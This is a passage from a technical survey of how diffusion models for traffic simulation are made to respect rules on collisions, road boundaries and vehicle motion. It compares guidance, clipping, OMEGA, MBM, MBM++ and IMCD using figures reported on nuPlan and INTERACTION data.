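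A large λ makes the correction overshoot because the sampler moves in finite steps. A step of size η moves a car with overlap u by 2ηλu. If 2ηλ equals 1, the step removes the overlap exactly. If it equals 4, a car with a 50 cm overlap moves 2 m, which leaves a 1.5 m gap. The penalty is then zero, so it doesn't move the car back. Later denoising steps may correct some of this error, but only while enough noise is left for the network to change the layout.

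Much smaller shifts can make a trajectory unrealistic. Suppose a model outputs ten positions per second, and guidance moves one of them forward by 20 cm to clear another car. The vehicle's speed is then 2 m/s too high for one interval and 2 m/s too low for the next. This change of 4 m/s in a tenth of a second is an acceleration of 40 m/s² in magnitude, while Waymax allows only 6 m/s². Naderiparizi and colleagues found a similar trade-off for static scenes, where guidance alone removed every infraction but made the model fit real scenes noticeably worse.

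### Guidance on the noisy sample

Guided diffusion came to traffic with *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (2022), usually known as CTG. According to Rempe, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Trace and Pace*, CTG built on Diffuser, a trajectory generator for robots, and focused on making vehicles follow formal traffic rules such as speed limits. At each denoising step, the network supplies the mean μ of the next, slightly less noisy sample. The sampler changes it to

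μ′ = μ − αβ²∇c(μ)

before adding fresh noise of strength β. Here α sets the strength of the guidance, and the factor β² makes the pushes smaller as generation proceeds.

CTG evaluates the constraint at μ, which still contains noise, so a rule written for finished traffic may not give a meaningful result. For example, if two cars are side by side in neighbouring lanes with their centres 3.5 m apart, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 m to each coordinate puts the centres less than 2 m apart in about 11% of cases. A separation rule then pushes the cars apart even though the original scene was fine. Rempe and colleagues note that hand-written constraint functions can run into numerical problems on such noisy inputs, while learned ones need training at every noise level.

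Chauhan and Gilpin's method, VFSI, also works on the noisy sample. Its step is

x′ = μ + βz − λ(t)∇E(x)

where z is random noise and the energy E is the sum of their separation and speed penalties over all vehicles and moments. The strength λ(t) = λ₀(t/T)² is greatest at the start, when t = T, and falls to zero at the end. The idea is to intervene while the trajectories are still taking shape, although this is also when the noise is worst. In their tests this schedule reached 94.2% validity, against 91.4% for a linear one and 89.7% for constant strength.

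For two centres D metres apart, with D below 2 m, the separation penalty (1/D − 1/2)² has a gradient of size

2(1/D − 1/2) / D²

which is 0.15 at 1.5 m, 12 at 0.5 m and 1,900 at 0.1 m. With a step size of 0.1, each vehicle moves 1.5 cm in the first case, 1.2 m in the second and 190 m in the third. No single strength suits all three. Chauhan and Gilpin report such gradient explosions in 8.3% of their dense scenarios. Dense traffic also produces competing gradients, as when a car overlaps one neighbour on its left and another on its right. The two pushes cancel and the car stays where it is.

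Guidance raised validity from 50.3% to 94.2%, cut collisions from 24.6% to 8.1%, and reduced the average distance from the recorded trajectories from 1.34 to 1.21 m. It added only about 14 milliseconds to an 80-millisecond step, because the program computes the gradient from a formula instead of differentiating the network. Chauhan and Gilpin conclude that the violations were noise rather than meaningful variety in how people drive.

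If 94.2% of trajectories are valid, at most 5.8% can contain a collision, so the 8.1% must count something else. The main text and the appendix also give different values for the safe distance (2.0 or 2.5 m) and the exponent in the schedule (2 or 0.7). In the densest traffic, above 0.12 agents per square metre, validity drops to 76.3%. At that density, cars measuring 4.5 by 2.0 m would need more than the available ground area, so either most of those agents were pedestrians or the paper defines density differently.

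### Guidance on the denoised estimate

Rempe and colleagues, whose model generates the paths of pedestrians, apply the constraint to the denoised estimate instead. They correct the estimate D(x; σ) to

D′ = D(x; σ) − αβ²∇ₓc(D(x; σ))

and then carry out the ordinary denoising step as if the network had produced D′. The constraint function now receives something that resembles a finished trajectory. The subscript x means that the gradient is with respect to the noisy sample, so the program has to differentiate through the whole network, which makes every step more expensive.

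Because this guidance passes through the network, it depends on which changes will last, so it acts strongly while the outcome is open and hardly at all afterwards. In the earlier two-lane example, with a noise level of σ = 0.5, moving the noisy sample 1 cm from the centre line (x = 0) moves the denoised estimate by about 12 cm, because the car could still end up in either lane. The same move at x = 1 has practically no effect, since the estimate already lies in the middle of the right-hand lane.

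Li and colleagues, who developed OMEGA, argue that a gradient can give inaccurate directions because it describes the network only very close to x. In the same example, if the slope at x = 0 stayed constant, a move of half a metre would shift the estimate by 6.1 m. It actually shifts it by 1.75 m, to the middle of the lane.

Guiding the controls can prevent some of the jerky motion. *Video2Track* (2026) reconstructs dangerous encounters from videos for use on test tracks. Its network predicts a sequence of controls, and a differentiable vehicle model computes the resulting trajectories. The program then evaluates the guidance energy on these trajectories and passes the gradient back to the controls. For example, accelerating by an extra 0.1 m/s² for two seconds puts a car 20 cm further forward and shifts the positions in between smoothly.

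### Clipping and projection

*Projection* moves a sample to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. This is trivial when the constraint is a range on a single number. For example, if a lorry has to be between 7 and 9 m long and the model produces 9.6 m, the projected length is 9 m.

Jiang and colleagues built a general version of this into SceneDiffuser, Waymo's traffic model of December 2024. They objected to guidance because it needs a differentiable cost and doesn't guarantee that the sample will satisfy the constraint. Their *generalised hard constraints* replace the denoised estimate with a clipped one at every step, so that the mean of the next sample becomes

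a·x + b·clip(D(x; σ))

where the noise schedule fixes a and b. The clipping function depends on the rule. For lengths and other ranges, it cuts off the excess. For the road rule, it minimises SceneDiffuser's squared-distance penalty. For collisions, it surrounds every vehicle with a repelling field, shaped like a rounded square, and searches for the layout in which the corners of all the vehicles feel the least repulsion. That last operation is only loosely a projection, as it minimises a potential and not the distance moved, and the search may end with some vehicles still touching.

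Jiang and colleagues compared clipping throughout generation with clipping only the finished scene. Both removed the overlaps, but clipping at the end left unrealistic layouts. A car pushed out of a queue at the end may land across two lanes, with no denoising steps left to straighten it or move the other cars. When the program clips at every step, the network receives the corrected scene as part of its next input and can rearrange the other cars around the one that was moved.

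This works only if the correction is large enough. When the program moved only the few positions where two vehicles overlapped, the network undid the change at the next step, presumably because a path with a kink looks like a noisy version of a straight one. Shifting a vehicle's entire trajectory worked better.

The constraints also brought the generated scenes closer to real ones. Jiang and colleagues' medium-sized model scored 0.516 on a composite measure of similarity to recorded traffic, and 0.558 with the collision constraint. A larger model without the constraint scored 0.549, and the recordings scored 0.593. Most of the gain came from the measure's collision component, which rose from 0.692 to 0.841.

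Li and colleagues object that projection and clipping introduce abrupt changes. For example, a cyclist's predicted path might run lengthwise through a parked car, drifting from 5 cm left of the car's centreline to 5 cm right of it. The nearest free position is on the left for the earlier moments and on the right for the later ones. If the car is 2.0 m wide and the cyclist 0.6 m, projecting each position separately makes the cyclist jump 2.6 m sideways between two frames. Projecting the trajectory as a whole would avoid this, but it requires solving a non-convex problem with two separate answers, one on each side of the car.

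### OMEGA: a constrained optimisation at every step

Li and colleagues' OMEGA also corrects the denoised estimate, but it limits how far each correction can go. In an ordinary denoising step, the sampler draws the next sample as

x′ = A·x̃ + C·x + β·z

where x̃ is the denoised estimate, x the current noisy sample and z fresh random noise. The noise schedule fixes the numbers A, C and β, so the estimate x̃ is the only part of the step that a correction can sensibly change. Li and colleagues call it the anchor. One step of OMEGA goes as follows.

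1. The network produces the estimate x̃, which covers the future positions, headings and speeds of the vehicles.
2. An optimiser looks for a nearby estimate x̂ that obeys the rules better and gives smoother acceleration and steering.
3. The sampler puts x̂ in place of x̃ in the formula above and draws x′.

The second step needs a definition of "nearby". Li and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Here the distributions are those of the next sample with and without the correction. Both are Gaussian with the same spread β, and their means differ by A(x̂ − x̃), so the divergence reduces to

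KL = A²‖x̂ − x̃‖² / (2β²)

Requiring it to stay below a number κ is therefore the same as limiting a distance:

‖x̂ − x̃‖ ≤ √(2κ)·β/A

With κ = 0.2, the value in all their experiments, √(2κ) is 0.63. The correction can shift the average next sample by no more than 0.63 times the standard deviation of the random noise that the step adds anyway. The complete problem is then to choose x̂ to maximise

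r(x̂) − A²‖x̂ − x̃‖² / (2β²)

subject to the distance limit and the constraints h(x̂) = 0 and g(x̂) ≤ 0. The function r rewards smooth driving, h contains the bicycle model and any prescribed states, and g contains the rules on road, heading and separation.

The limit tightens automatically as the noise disappears. If A = 0.2 and β = 0.7 early in the process, the estimate may move by up to 2.2 of the model's internal units, enough to change a car's lane or the order of the cars. If A = 0.6 and β = 0.1 near the end, it may move by only 0.11. But the limit applies to each step separately, so OMEGA can still move fairly far from the original model. Twenty steps at the full divergence of 0.2 add up to 4.

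Sometimes no valid scene lies within the permitted distance, so Li and colleagues implement many of the constraints as squared penalties, which the optimiser reduces as far as it can. OMEGA therefore does not guarantee a valid scene.

They demonstrate the effect of the limit on a toy problem in which a model has learned five separate clusters of points in a plane, and the objective rewards closeness to a sixth point outside them all. Without the limit, many samples end up in the empty space between the clusters. With it, the five clusters remain, and the samples gather closer to the sixth point but still near the learned data. In traffic, only 18.21% of scenes were valid when the limit was removed, fewer than with no correction at all.

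### Fixing single-vehicle motion before interaction

In OMEGA, Li and colleagues split generation into two phases rather than applying all the rules from the beginning. Early in the process, the gap between two cars in the averaged estimate may not correspond to any real gap, so a separation rule can needlessly conflict with the rules on road and motion.

In the first, called Warm-up, the sampler denoises the whole 8-second future together and stops before all the noise is removed. The optimiser applies only rules that concern one vehicle at a time: the bicycle model, staying on the road, heading, prescribed states and smoothness.

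In the second phase, Rolling-Zero, the sampler works through the future one frame at a time. It removes all the noise from the current frame, leaves the later frames slightly noisy and keeps the earlier ones fixed. The separation rule now applies too, using the latest positions of the other vehicles. Because those positions are given, the optimiser can treat each vehicle separately, so a program could process them in parallel. The underlying generator, Nexus, can handle frames with different amounts of noise because its developers trained it on such mixtures.

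Both phases were necessary. Without Rolling-Zero, the vehicles drove very smoothly, but 34.35% of scenes contained a collision, compared with 17.36% with it, and validity was 60.49%. Without Warm-up, errors accumulated from frame to frame and no scenes were valid. Applying every rule throughout both phases gave 52.05% validity. Using both phases without any rules gave 33.47%, barely more than plain Nexus.

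### What the corrections achieve

Li and colleagues count a scene as valid if no vehicle's box overlaps another, no vehicle leaves the drivable region and every vehicle's speed, acceleration, jerk, yaw rate, sideways acceleration and curvature stay within fixed limits, for the entire 8 seconds. They gave the generator two seconds of recorded history from each of 4,096 nuPlan scenarios and drew four futures for each. They also added the earlier correction methods to the same Nexus model, with these results:

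| Method | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a vehicle off the road | Scenes with feasible motion | Valid scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.12% | 40.13% | 88.63% | 32.35% |
| Clipping, as in SceneDiffuser | 49.05% | 11.57% | 50.29% | 26.06% |
| Guidance on the noisy mean, as in CTG | 26.02% | 9.97% | 81.72% | 50.41% |
| Guidance through the network (DPS) | 27.25% | 11.34% | 83.55% | 47.19% |
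| OMEGA | 17.36% | 10.39% | 91.91% | 72.27% |
| Recorded driving | 13.62% | 0.00% | 81.22% | 71.67% |

Clipping kept most vehicles on the road but made the motion infeasible in half the scenes, which is consistent with the objection about abrupt changes. Both kinds of guidance sharply reduced collisions and off-road driving, but they were too weak to prevent collisions in a quarter of the scenes and strong enough to make the motion less feasible than before. Guidance on the noisy mean did slightly better than guidance through the network, so using the denoised estimate gave no advantage here, despite the theoretical case for it. Li and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves, and a team that specialised in clipping might have got better results from it.

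OMEGA's scenes are not necessarily as good as the recordings, even though their scores match. The recordings, which contain measurement noise, fail only on overlaps and infeasible motion. Their vehicles never leave the road, whereas a vehicle does so in one in ten of OMEGA's scenes. On Waymo data, which Nexus had not seen in training, OMEGA raised validity from 61.71% to 81.95%, still below the recordings' 89.33%. All the validity figures for generated scenes may be too high because Nexus produces a frame only every half second, in which time a car at 13 m/s travels 6.5 m. If the checker examines only those frames, it could miss two cars passing through each other at a junction.

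The improvement was larger when an engineer prescribed where a vehicle should end up. Li and colleagues chose one or two vehicles in each of 25 scenarios and gave them four different sets of destinations, making 100 cases. Nexus tended to deform the path abruptly to reach the destination, and only 11% of its scenes were valid. With OMEGA, 80% were. SceneDiffuser had similar difficulties with prescribed positions. Jiang and colleagues judged 100 scenes in which a vehicle had to cut in, tailgate or perform another manoeuvre, and counted 40 as successful.

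OMEGA needs about 5 seconds to optimise an 8-second scene, and applying all the rules throughout would take 39 seconds. For a batch of ordinary scenes, rejection sampling, which discards the failures, may well be faster. At 32.35% validity, plain Nexus needs 3.1 draws per valid scene, while OMEGA needs 1.4 draws of 5 seconds each, or about 7 seconds. Rejection sampling is therefore faster if a plain draw takes less than 2.2 seconds. With prescribed destinations, this threshold drops to about 0.7 seconds. These figures are averages, and the comparison would be very different at a crowded junction where one draw in a thousand is valid.

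Closed-loop testing is more demanding for OMEGA because it requires repeated replanning. If each of the 40 replanning cycles in a 20-second rollout took 5 seconds, the rollout would take more than three minutes to compute. Li and colleagues expect to reduce this time by optimising the vehicles in parallel, but leave that to future work.

Several of the remaining failures come from outside the optimiser. If two vehicles already overlap in the recorded history, the generated future starts with a collision. If part of the map is missing, the road rule lacks the data it needs, and vehicles may leave the road. Small errors in Rolling-Zero can make parked cars creep. If Nexus proposes a very unrealistic trajectory, the permitted correction may be too small to fix it. Li and colleagues recommend improving the underlying model in that case.

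## Training the generator to respect the constraints

The corrections described so far repair the network's output without changing the network. An engineer can also train the network to take account of the rules. This takes days of computing time, but the network then learns to arrange the rest of the traffic around a correction. A group at the University of British Columbia and the Vancouver company Inverted AI has published four such methods since 2023, each addressing a weakness in the previous one.

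### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The group's first method, Gen-neG, comes from *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance*, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2024. Gen-neG uses the checker-labelled scenes described earlier to train a classifier C, which estimates from a noisy scene x how likely the finished scene is to be valid. During generation, the sampler adds the classifier's gradient to the score:

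s(x; σ) + ∇log C(x; σ)

By Bayes' rule, p(x)·C(x) is proportional to the density of noisy versions of only the valid scenes, so a perfect classifier would give the same distribution as rejection sampling without discarding any samples. The group proved this, but a real classifier only approximates the perfect one.

The classifier needs plenty of invalid examples, so the group trains it on equal numbers of valid and invalid scenes. That makes invalid scenes look more common than they are, which matters because

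∇log C = (1 − C) · ∇log(C / (1 − C))

Changing the proportion of valid examples adds a constant to the log-odds, log(C / (1 − C)), which leaves their gradient the same but changes the factor 1 − C. Suppose 95% of a model's scenes are valid, and a noisy scene is equally typical of valid and invalid ones. The correct C is 0.95, so the factor should be 0.05. A classifier trained on equal numbers of valid and invalid scenes gives C = 0.5 and a factor of 0.5, so its push is ten times too strong and keeps cars too far from the kerb and from each other. Gen-neG weights the examples to restore the true proportions. Without the weights, infractions on the checkerboard problem fell to 0.03%, but the model left the edges of the permitted squares sparsely filled and fitted the data much worse.

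In the preprint's traffic test, plain diffusion had an infraction rate (the share of generated scenes that were invalid) of 29.3%. A classifier that judged each vehicle separately reduced this to 17.2%, and adding a second classifier reduced it to 12.2%. Each classifier adds a forward and a backward pass to every denoising step, so the group also trained a single network to reproduce the combined score. That network's infraction rate was 5.6%, less than half that of the model it copied, perhaps because it learned from noisy versions of real scenes, which were all valid.

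### MBM: building the rule into the score

Naderiparizi and colleagues dropped the classifier and put the constraint function directly into the model. They call the result a *manually bridged model* (MBM). The derivation starts from the density they want at each noise level:

p′(x; σ) = p(x; σ) · exp(−γ(σ)·c(x)) / Z(σ)

where c is the constraint function, γ sets its strength and Z makes the total probability 1. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to x removes Z, which doesn't depend on x, and leaves

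s′(x; σ) = s(x; σ) − γ(σ)∇c(x)

The last term is the *bridge*. It looks just like guidance, where no finite strength removes every violation. In MBM, however, γ grows without limit as the noise disappears. For the road rule, Naderiparizi and colleagues use γ = 1/(100σ²). A scene with a violation of c = 1 then has its probability density multiplied by the following factor:

| Noise level σ | Strength γ | Factor exp(−γc) |
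|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The rule hardly matters while the sampler is still choosing the layout, but it is almost absolute by the end. Smaller violations persist until later in sampling. For a small violation, with c = 0.0001, the factor is still 0.99 at σ = 0.01 and 0.78 at σ = 0.002, where many diffusion samplers stop. Naderiparizi and colleagues continue down to σ = 0.0002, which reduces the factor to about 10⁻¹¹. They enforce several rules at once by adding the bridges together.

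In the limit of zero noise, p′ puts no probability outside the feasible set. Outside the set, c is positive, so the exponential goes to zero while p stays finite. Z does not go to zero, because the exponential equals 1 everywhere inside the set.

The paper does not prove that a sampler following s′ ends up in the feasible set, as it acknowledges. A proof would need further conditions, including that the average violation does not exceed the average squared gradient. Roughly, this means that a large violation must come with a gradient the sampler can follow to reduce it. Overlap area does not always provide one, as in the earlier example of the motorcycle inside the lorry.

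In *BridgeGuard*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that the bridge does guarantee a valid result under certain conditions. The proof covers an idealised process in continuous time, and they note that it does not extend to their own system, which uses a learned constraint function and finite steps. That system, from Bosch Research and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies the bridge to planners, and it has to learn the constraint function because a planner on the road cannot know in advance where other vehicles will be. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop driving benchmark, it raised one planner's success rate from 58.18% to 74.09% and another's from 74.99% to 76.36%. These results are evidence from outside the original group that the bridge term works, but they don't show how well it works for training a generator, because Qiu and colleagues left the planners' networks unchanged.

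### Why the network also needs the gradient as an input

MBM uses the ordinary denoising loss, with the bridge included in the model's output, so the network has to learn the correct score minus the bridge. It can learn to cancel a bridge that pushes the wrong way if real scenes provide enough examples. The bridge should keep most of its effect in situations that never appear in real scenes, such as two deeply overlapping cars at low noise.

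The bridge is hard to cancel because it switches on abruptly. Adding −γ∇c to the score moves the denoised estimate by −σ²γ∇c. For collisions, γ is 1/(10σ²), so the shift is −∇c/10 at every noise level. Suppose the model's units are metres and two cars in a real scene, each 2.0 m wide, are almost bumper to bumper. The bridge does nothing if the added noise leaves them a millimetre apart, but if they overlap by a millimetre, the gradient has size 2.0 and the bridge moves each car's estimate by 20 cm. The network has to undo such a jump for any of the 300 pairs, using only the noisy positions.

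Naderiparizi and colleagues found that adding the bridge alone increased the variance of the loss and made training unstable. They solved this by also feeding ∇c to the network, which then only has to learn how much of a known push to undo. On the checkerboard, models without this input took about 250,000 training steps to reach their best fit, and models with it took 20,000 to 30,000.

Noise changes the vehicles' sizes as well as their positions, so in very noisy scenes the rules were applied to enormous vehicles far off the map, and the resulting gradients overwhelmed the rest of the training signal. Dividing the noisy scene by √(1 + σ²) before applying the rules brought the vehicles back to a normal size and onto the map.

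### What guidance costs in the placement test

Naderiparizi and colleagues tested these variants on placing up to 25 vehicles on a road image from one of 70 locations. They trained a standard diffusion model for 950,000 steps and each variant that needed training for another 300,000. The fit score below is essentially the negative of the denoising error on held-out real scenes, so values closer to zero are better.

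| Model | Scenes with an infraction | Fit to real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 23.00% | −0.94 |
| Bridge as guidance, no further training | 0.00% | −1.53 |
| Gradient as input, no bridge | 24.52% | −0.94 |
| Bridge, no gradient as input | 0.25% | −1.20 |
| MBM (bridge and gradient as input) | 0.10% | −0.95 |

Guidance had the fewest infractions, but its error in restoring noisy real scenes was 63% higher than that of standard diffusion. MBM's error was 1% higher, and one in a thousand of its scenes was invalid. Giving the network the gradient without the bridge did not help, so the gradient alone is not enough for the network to learn the constraints. A low restoration error doesn't rule out odd layouts, because it does not directly measure whether generated scenes look real.

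For single scenes, MBM has little advantage over rejection sampling from standard diffusion, which needs only 1.3 draws per valid scene. Over 40 replanning cycles, however, a complete valid run would take 1.04 attempts at MBM's infraction rate, compared with tens of thousands with standard diffusion. But MBM only places vehicles at one instant, and Naderiparizi and colleagues described their first attempts at generating trajectories as promising but unfinished. MBM also needs a fair amount of manual tuning, and they warn that a badly tuned model tends to produce "garbage samples" that are nonetheless safe.

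### MBM++: checking the estimate and freezing the network

*Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, March 2026) extended the approach to trajectories. Its method, MBM++, applies the rules to the denoised estimate instead of the noisy sample, which makes the gradients more reliable at high noise levels. MBM++ also keeps the original network frozen, whereas MBM retrains all of it and may damage what it has learned about traffic.

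1. The frozen network produces its usual denoised estimate.
2. The program computes the gradient of the constraint function at that estimate. It does not differentiate through the network, which saves time and memory.
3. A small trainable network converts the gradient into a form that the program can add to the frozen network's input. The frozen network then runs again and produces a new estimate.
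4. The program subtracts the gradient, multiplied by γ, from the new estimate.

Training adjusts only the small network in step 3, using the ordinary denoising loss. The same procedure works for flow matching.

Liang and colleagues mainly compare their method with MPGD, a guidance method that Yutong He and colleagues published in 2024. MPGD uses the same gradient of the denoised estimate, but only during generation, with no training. Liang and colleagues leave out the pretrained decoder that the original MPGD uses to bring each corrected sample back towards realistic data, so their baseline is guidance in its simplest form.

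They first trained the models on simulations of ten balls bouncing around a closed box for 100 time steps. The balls must not overlap or leave the box. With 200 denoising steps, the diffusion models gave these results:

| Method | Overlaps | Outside the box | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 38.12% | 6.29% | −21.7 |
| MPGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | −27.1 |
| MBM | 2.86% | 1.91% | −22.2 |
| MBM++ | 0.01% | 0.03% | −22.8 |

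As in the placement test, guidance removed every violation but had the worst fit. MBM++ removed almost as many violations with a much smaller loss of fit. The flow-matching version was less successful, reducing overlaps from 29.17% to 2.35%. Guidance reduced them to 1.03% but had a far worse fit.

The second test used INTERACTION, a dataset of real traffic. The model sees one second of driving and predicts the next three seconds for every vehicle. Liang and colleagues started from DJINN, an existing diffusion model for joint trajectories, and tried four locations, again with 200 denoising steps:

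| Location | Off-road: DJINN | Off-road: MPGD | Off-road: MBM++ | Collisions: DJINN | Collisions: MPGD | Collisions: MBM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, Germany | 8.12% | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| Roundabout, Germany | 22.03% | 1.78% | 2.49% | 1.48% | 1.62% | 1.57% |
| Intersection, US | 1.25% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 1.24% | 1.13% | 0.92% |
| Roundabout, US | 8.50% | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.10% | 1.13% | 1.12% |

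Simple guidance had a lower off-road rate than MBM++ at all four locations. MBM++ had slightly fewer collisions than guidance at every location, but on the roundabouts both methods had slightly more than the uncorrected model. Accuracy is the best argument for the extra training. At the merge, the closest of six MBM++ predictions was on average 0.180 m from the real path, compared with 0.195 m for MPGD and 0.194 m for DJINN.

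None of these methods prevents collisions particularly well. However, Critic SMC, an older method that discards unpromising samples during generation, had collision rates below 0.1% at the intersection and both roundabouts. Its paths were less accurate, with errors of about 0.45 m, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 m for MBM++.

The theoretical support for MBM++ is also limited. Liang and colleagues prove that the gradient at the estimate approaches the gradient at the noisy sample as the noise disappears. The proof requires the constraint's gradient to change smoothly, but the gradient of overlap area jumps as soon as two cars touch. Even where the gradient is smooth, the result only justifies replacing one gradient with the other, and Liang and colleagues expect some violations to remain.

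### IMCD: training on what happens during generation

MBM and MBM++ learn from real scenes with added noise, which causes a mismatch between training and generation that the group set out to fix in July 2026. Suppose two cars in a real queue stand 50 cm apart, and the program adds noise of 5 cm to each car's position. For the noisy cars to overlap by 30 cm, the gap would have to shrink by 80 cm, or 11 standard deviations, so training at this noise level will never include such a case. But during generation, the sampler can easily make an error early on, when the noise is large, and still have two cars overlapping by 30 cm when only 5 cm of noise is left. The network then has to repair a scene unlike any it was trained on.

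Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, measured this with the bouncing balls. They compared constraint violations in the denoised estimates for noisy real trajectories and for half-finished generated ones. The violations were similar at high noise levels, but at low noise levels they almost vanished for the real trajectories and persisted for the generated ones.

Their method, IMCD, therefore trains on complete generation runs. The authors call these runs rollouts, but they are passes through the denoising steps, not simulated drives. For each training update:

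1. The program starts from pure noise and carries out every denoising step, on the same schedule that it will use after training.
2. At each step, the frozen original network supplies an estimate and the constraint gradient at that estimate. The trainable copy receives the gradient as an input, and the program also uses it to correct the copy's output.
3. The program evaluates the constraint function on the finished sample only.
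4. It differentiates the result back through all the steps and updates the trainable parts. These include small additions to the copy's frozen weights, called LoRA adapters.

The complete loss is

L = (denoising error on real data) + κ · (violation in the generated sample)

The first term keeps the model close to real traffic. The program sets κ so that both terms have the same size in each batch; otherwise the second would shrink as violations became rare. MBM and MBM++ set the strength of the correction to γ = k/σ², where engineers find the constant k by trial and error. IMCD learns the strength instead, using a small network that outputs both the multiplier and the power of σ for each sample and noise level. If the road and collision gradients conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of each before combining them.

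Liang and colleagues use the chain rule to prove that step 4 gives the exact gradient of the average violation in the model's own finished samples. This means that training reduces the right quantity, though the proof doesn't limit how much violation remains. They also repeat the argument that the density ends up inside the feasible set, but the derivation treats the learned strength as a constant even though it varies with the sample.

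### How IMCD performs on INTERACTION

Liang and colleagues repeated the INTERACTION tests with only 20 denoising steps. The table gives the results for the German merge and roundabout. "Sideways" is the largest movement at right angles to a vehicle's heading in a single frame (a tenth of a second), taken across all vehicles in six samples and then averaged over the test.

| Method | Merge: off-road | Merge: collisions | Merge: sideways | Roundabout: off-road | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: sideways |
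|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 9.03% | 0.42% | 0.41 m | 23.92% | 1.70% | 0.49 m |
| MPGD | 3.78% | 0.29% | 0.34 m | 11.96% | 1.42% | 0.65 m |
| MBM++ | 3.73% | 0.29% | 0.31 m | 12.42% | 1.40% | 0.61 m |
| IMCD | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.43 m | 1.22% | 0.01% | 1.06 m |
| Recorded driving | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02 m | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.06 m |

IMCD reduced off-road driving to about a tenth of the rate of MPGD and MBM++ at both locations and nearly eliminated collisions. Its off-road rate was 0.05% at the US intersection, with no collisions, and 0.25% at the US roundabout, with a collision rate of 0.06%. Its accuracy at the merge, 0.18 m, was about the same as that of the other methods. A version trained for three days without the LoRA adapters and then three more with them reduced off-road driving at the merge to 0.04%.

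The infraction rates cover only one vehicle per scene, called the ego vehicle even though no planner controls it. A collision rate of 0.00% therefore doesn't show that the other vehicles avoided each other. This is a serious gap for a safety test, because a pile-up elsewhere in the scene could block the ego vehicle's path.

The sideways figures are even more worrying. On the roundabout, IMCD's worst vehicle typically moved more than a metre sideways in a tenth of a second. Either it slid across the road or its heading didn't match its direction of travel, and no real car could do either. Standard diffusion already had this problem, and IMCD doubled it, probably because the training penalises leaving the road and overlapping but includes no rule about how a vehicle moves. Adding the bicycle model to IMCD's constraints might help a lot, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

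Much of IMCD's advantage comes from the small number of denoising steps. At the merge, MPGD had an off-road rate of 0.29% with 200 steps, about the same as IMCD's 0.30% with 20. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers, whose uncorrected models also have slightly different rates (8.12% and 9.03%). IMCD runs two networks per step, so it needs about 40 network evaluations per sample where MPGD needs 200. This would make generation roughly five times faster, which matters a lot for a simulator that replans 40 times in a run. IMCD also had a lower collision rate, 0.00% against MPGD's 0.32%.

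The bouncing balls show the same effect more clearly, because Liang and colleagues varied the number of steps for MPGD within one experiment. MPGD had no violations at any setting, but with 50 steps the balls jittered so much that their total kinetic energy changed by up to 29.7 units between frames, compared with 0.3 in the real simulation. The maximum change fell to 0.4 with 200 steps, while IMCD kept it to 0.6 with 50. Simple guidance may therefore produce smooth, valid motion if an engineer can run 200 steps. However, at 50 steps, where the paper reports fit scores for both methods, MPGD's was clearly worse than IMCD's.

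Another experiment isolated the effect of training on complete runs by training the same small components in two ways, without the LoRA adapters. Training on noisy real trajectories left overlaps in 2.83% of frames, and training on complete runs left them in 0.01%. This supports the group's explanation of the mismatch. But MBM++, which also learns from noisy real trajectories, had no overlaps in the same 50-step test, although its motion was jittery, with an energy change of 41.1. The mismatch therefore does not always result in violations, since a strong enough correction can remove them but make the motion worse.

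Low infraction rates are easy to achieve if the generated paths don't have to be realistic. DPOK, a reinforcement-learning method in the same comparison, had a collision rate of only 0.03% at the merge, but even the closest of its six predictions was on average 3.45 m from the real path.

### From ordinary traffic to deliberate hazards

All the traffic tests of these four methods involve ordinary driving. The models learn from valid recordings and are scored on how well they reproduce such recordings without infractions. None of the tests includes an adversary, so the low infraction rates may not carry over to generators that create hazards.

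An engineer who wants an adversary would at least have to exempt intended crashes from the collision rule. Otherwise, because γ grows without limit, the rule would eventually outweigh any hazard objective of fixed strength, and the model could still produce near misses but hardly any crashes. Excluding the adversary-ego pair from the overlap calculation would allow those two to collide while the rule still applied to every other pair.

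Adding a hazard objective would also bring back the mismatch that IMCD was designed to remove. IMCD learns to correct the errors its generator makes when producing ordinary traffic. An objective that pulls one car towards another during generation leads to different intermediate scenes with different errors, which the learned corrections may not fix. The obvious remedy is to include the hazard objective in training, so that the network learns to keep the scene valid while the objective pushes it towards a crash, but none of the four papers does this.

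## Making vehicles react to one another over time

Two cars reach a narrow merge at the same moment. In recorded traffic, each of them goes first half the time while the other waits. A model that predicts the cars separately can learn this perfectly, giving each a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of waiting. But if it then draws the two futures independently, four outcomes appear instead of two:

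| Outcome | Recorded traffic | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 50% | 25% |
| B goes, A waits | 50% | 25% |
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Both wait | 0% | 25% |

When a model samples the moves of two merging cars independently and either is equally likely to go first, both go or both wait in half the generated scenes. Each car's move is still plausible on its own. More information about the past helps only partly. If the cars' positions and speeds make it 90% likely that car A goes first, both cars still go in 9% of scenes and both wait in another 9%. Among scenes with five separate merges at even odds, only one in 32 is coherent throughout. Rahmani and colleagues point out that predicting each vehicle from a shared context captures the influence of that context but does not ensure that the vehicles' futures are compatible.

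Training on whole scenes doesn't automatically fix this. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro et al., 2025) compared several approaches on Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 recorded scenarios. The baseline predicted six futures per vehicle and combined them by multiplying their probabilities. Scoring whole scenes when training the same network reduced the share of colliding road users only from 0.94% to 0.93% and made positions less accurate. A more elaborate network lowered the share to 0.85%. Models that sampled entire scenes from a learned distribution predicted positions most accurately but had more collisions, between 1.14% and 1.65%.

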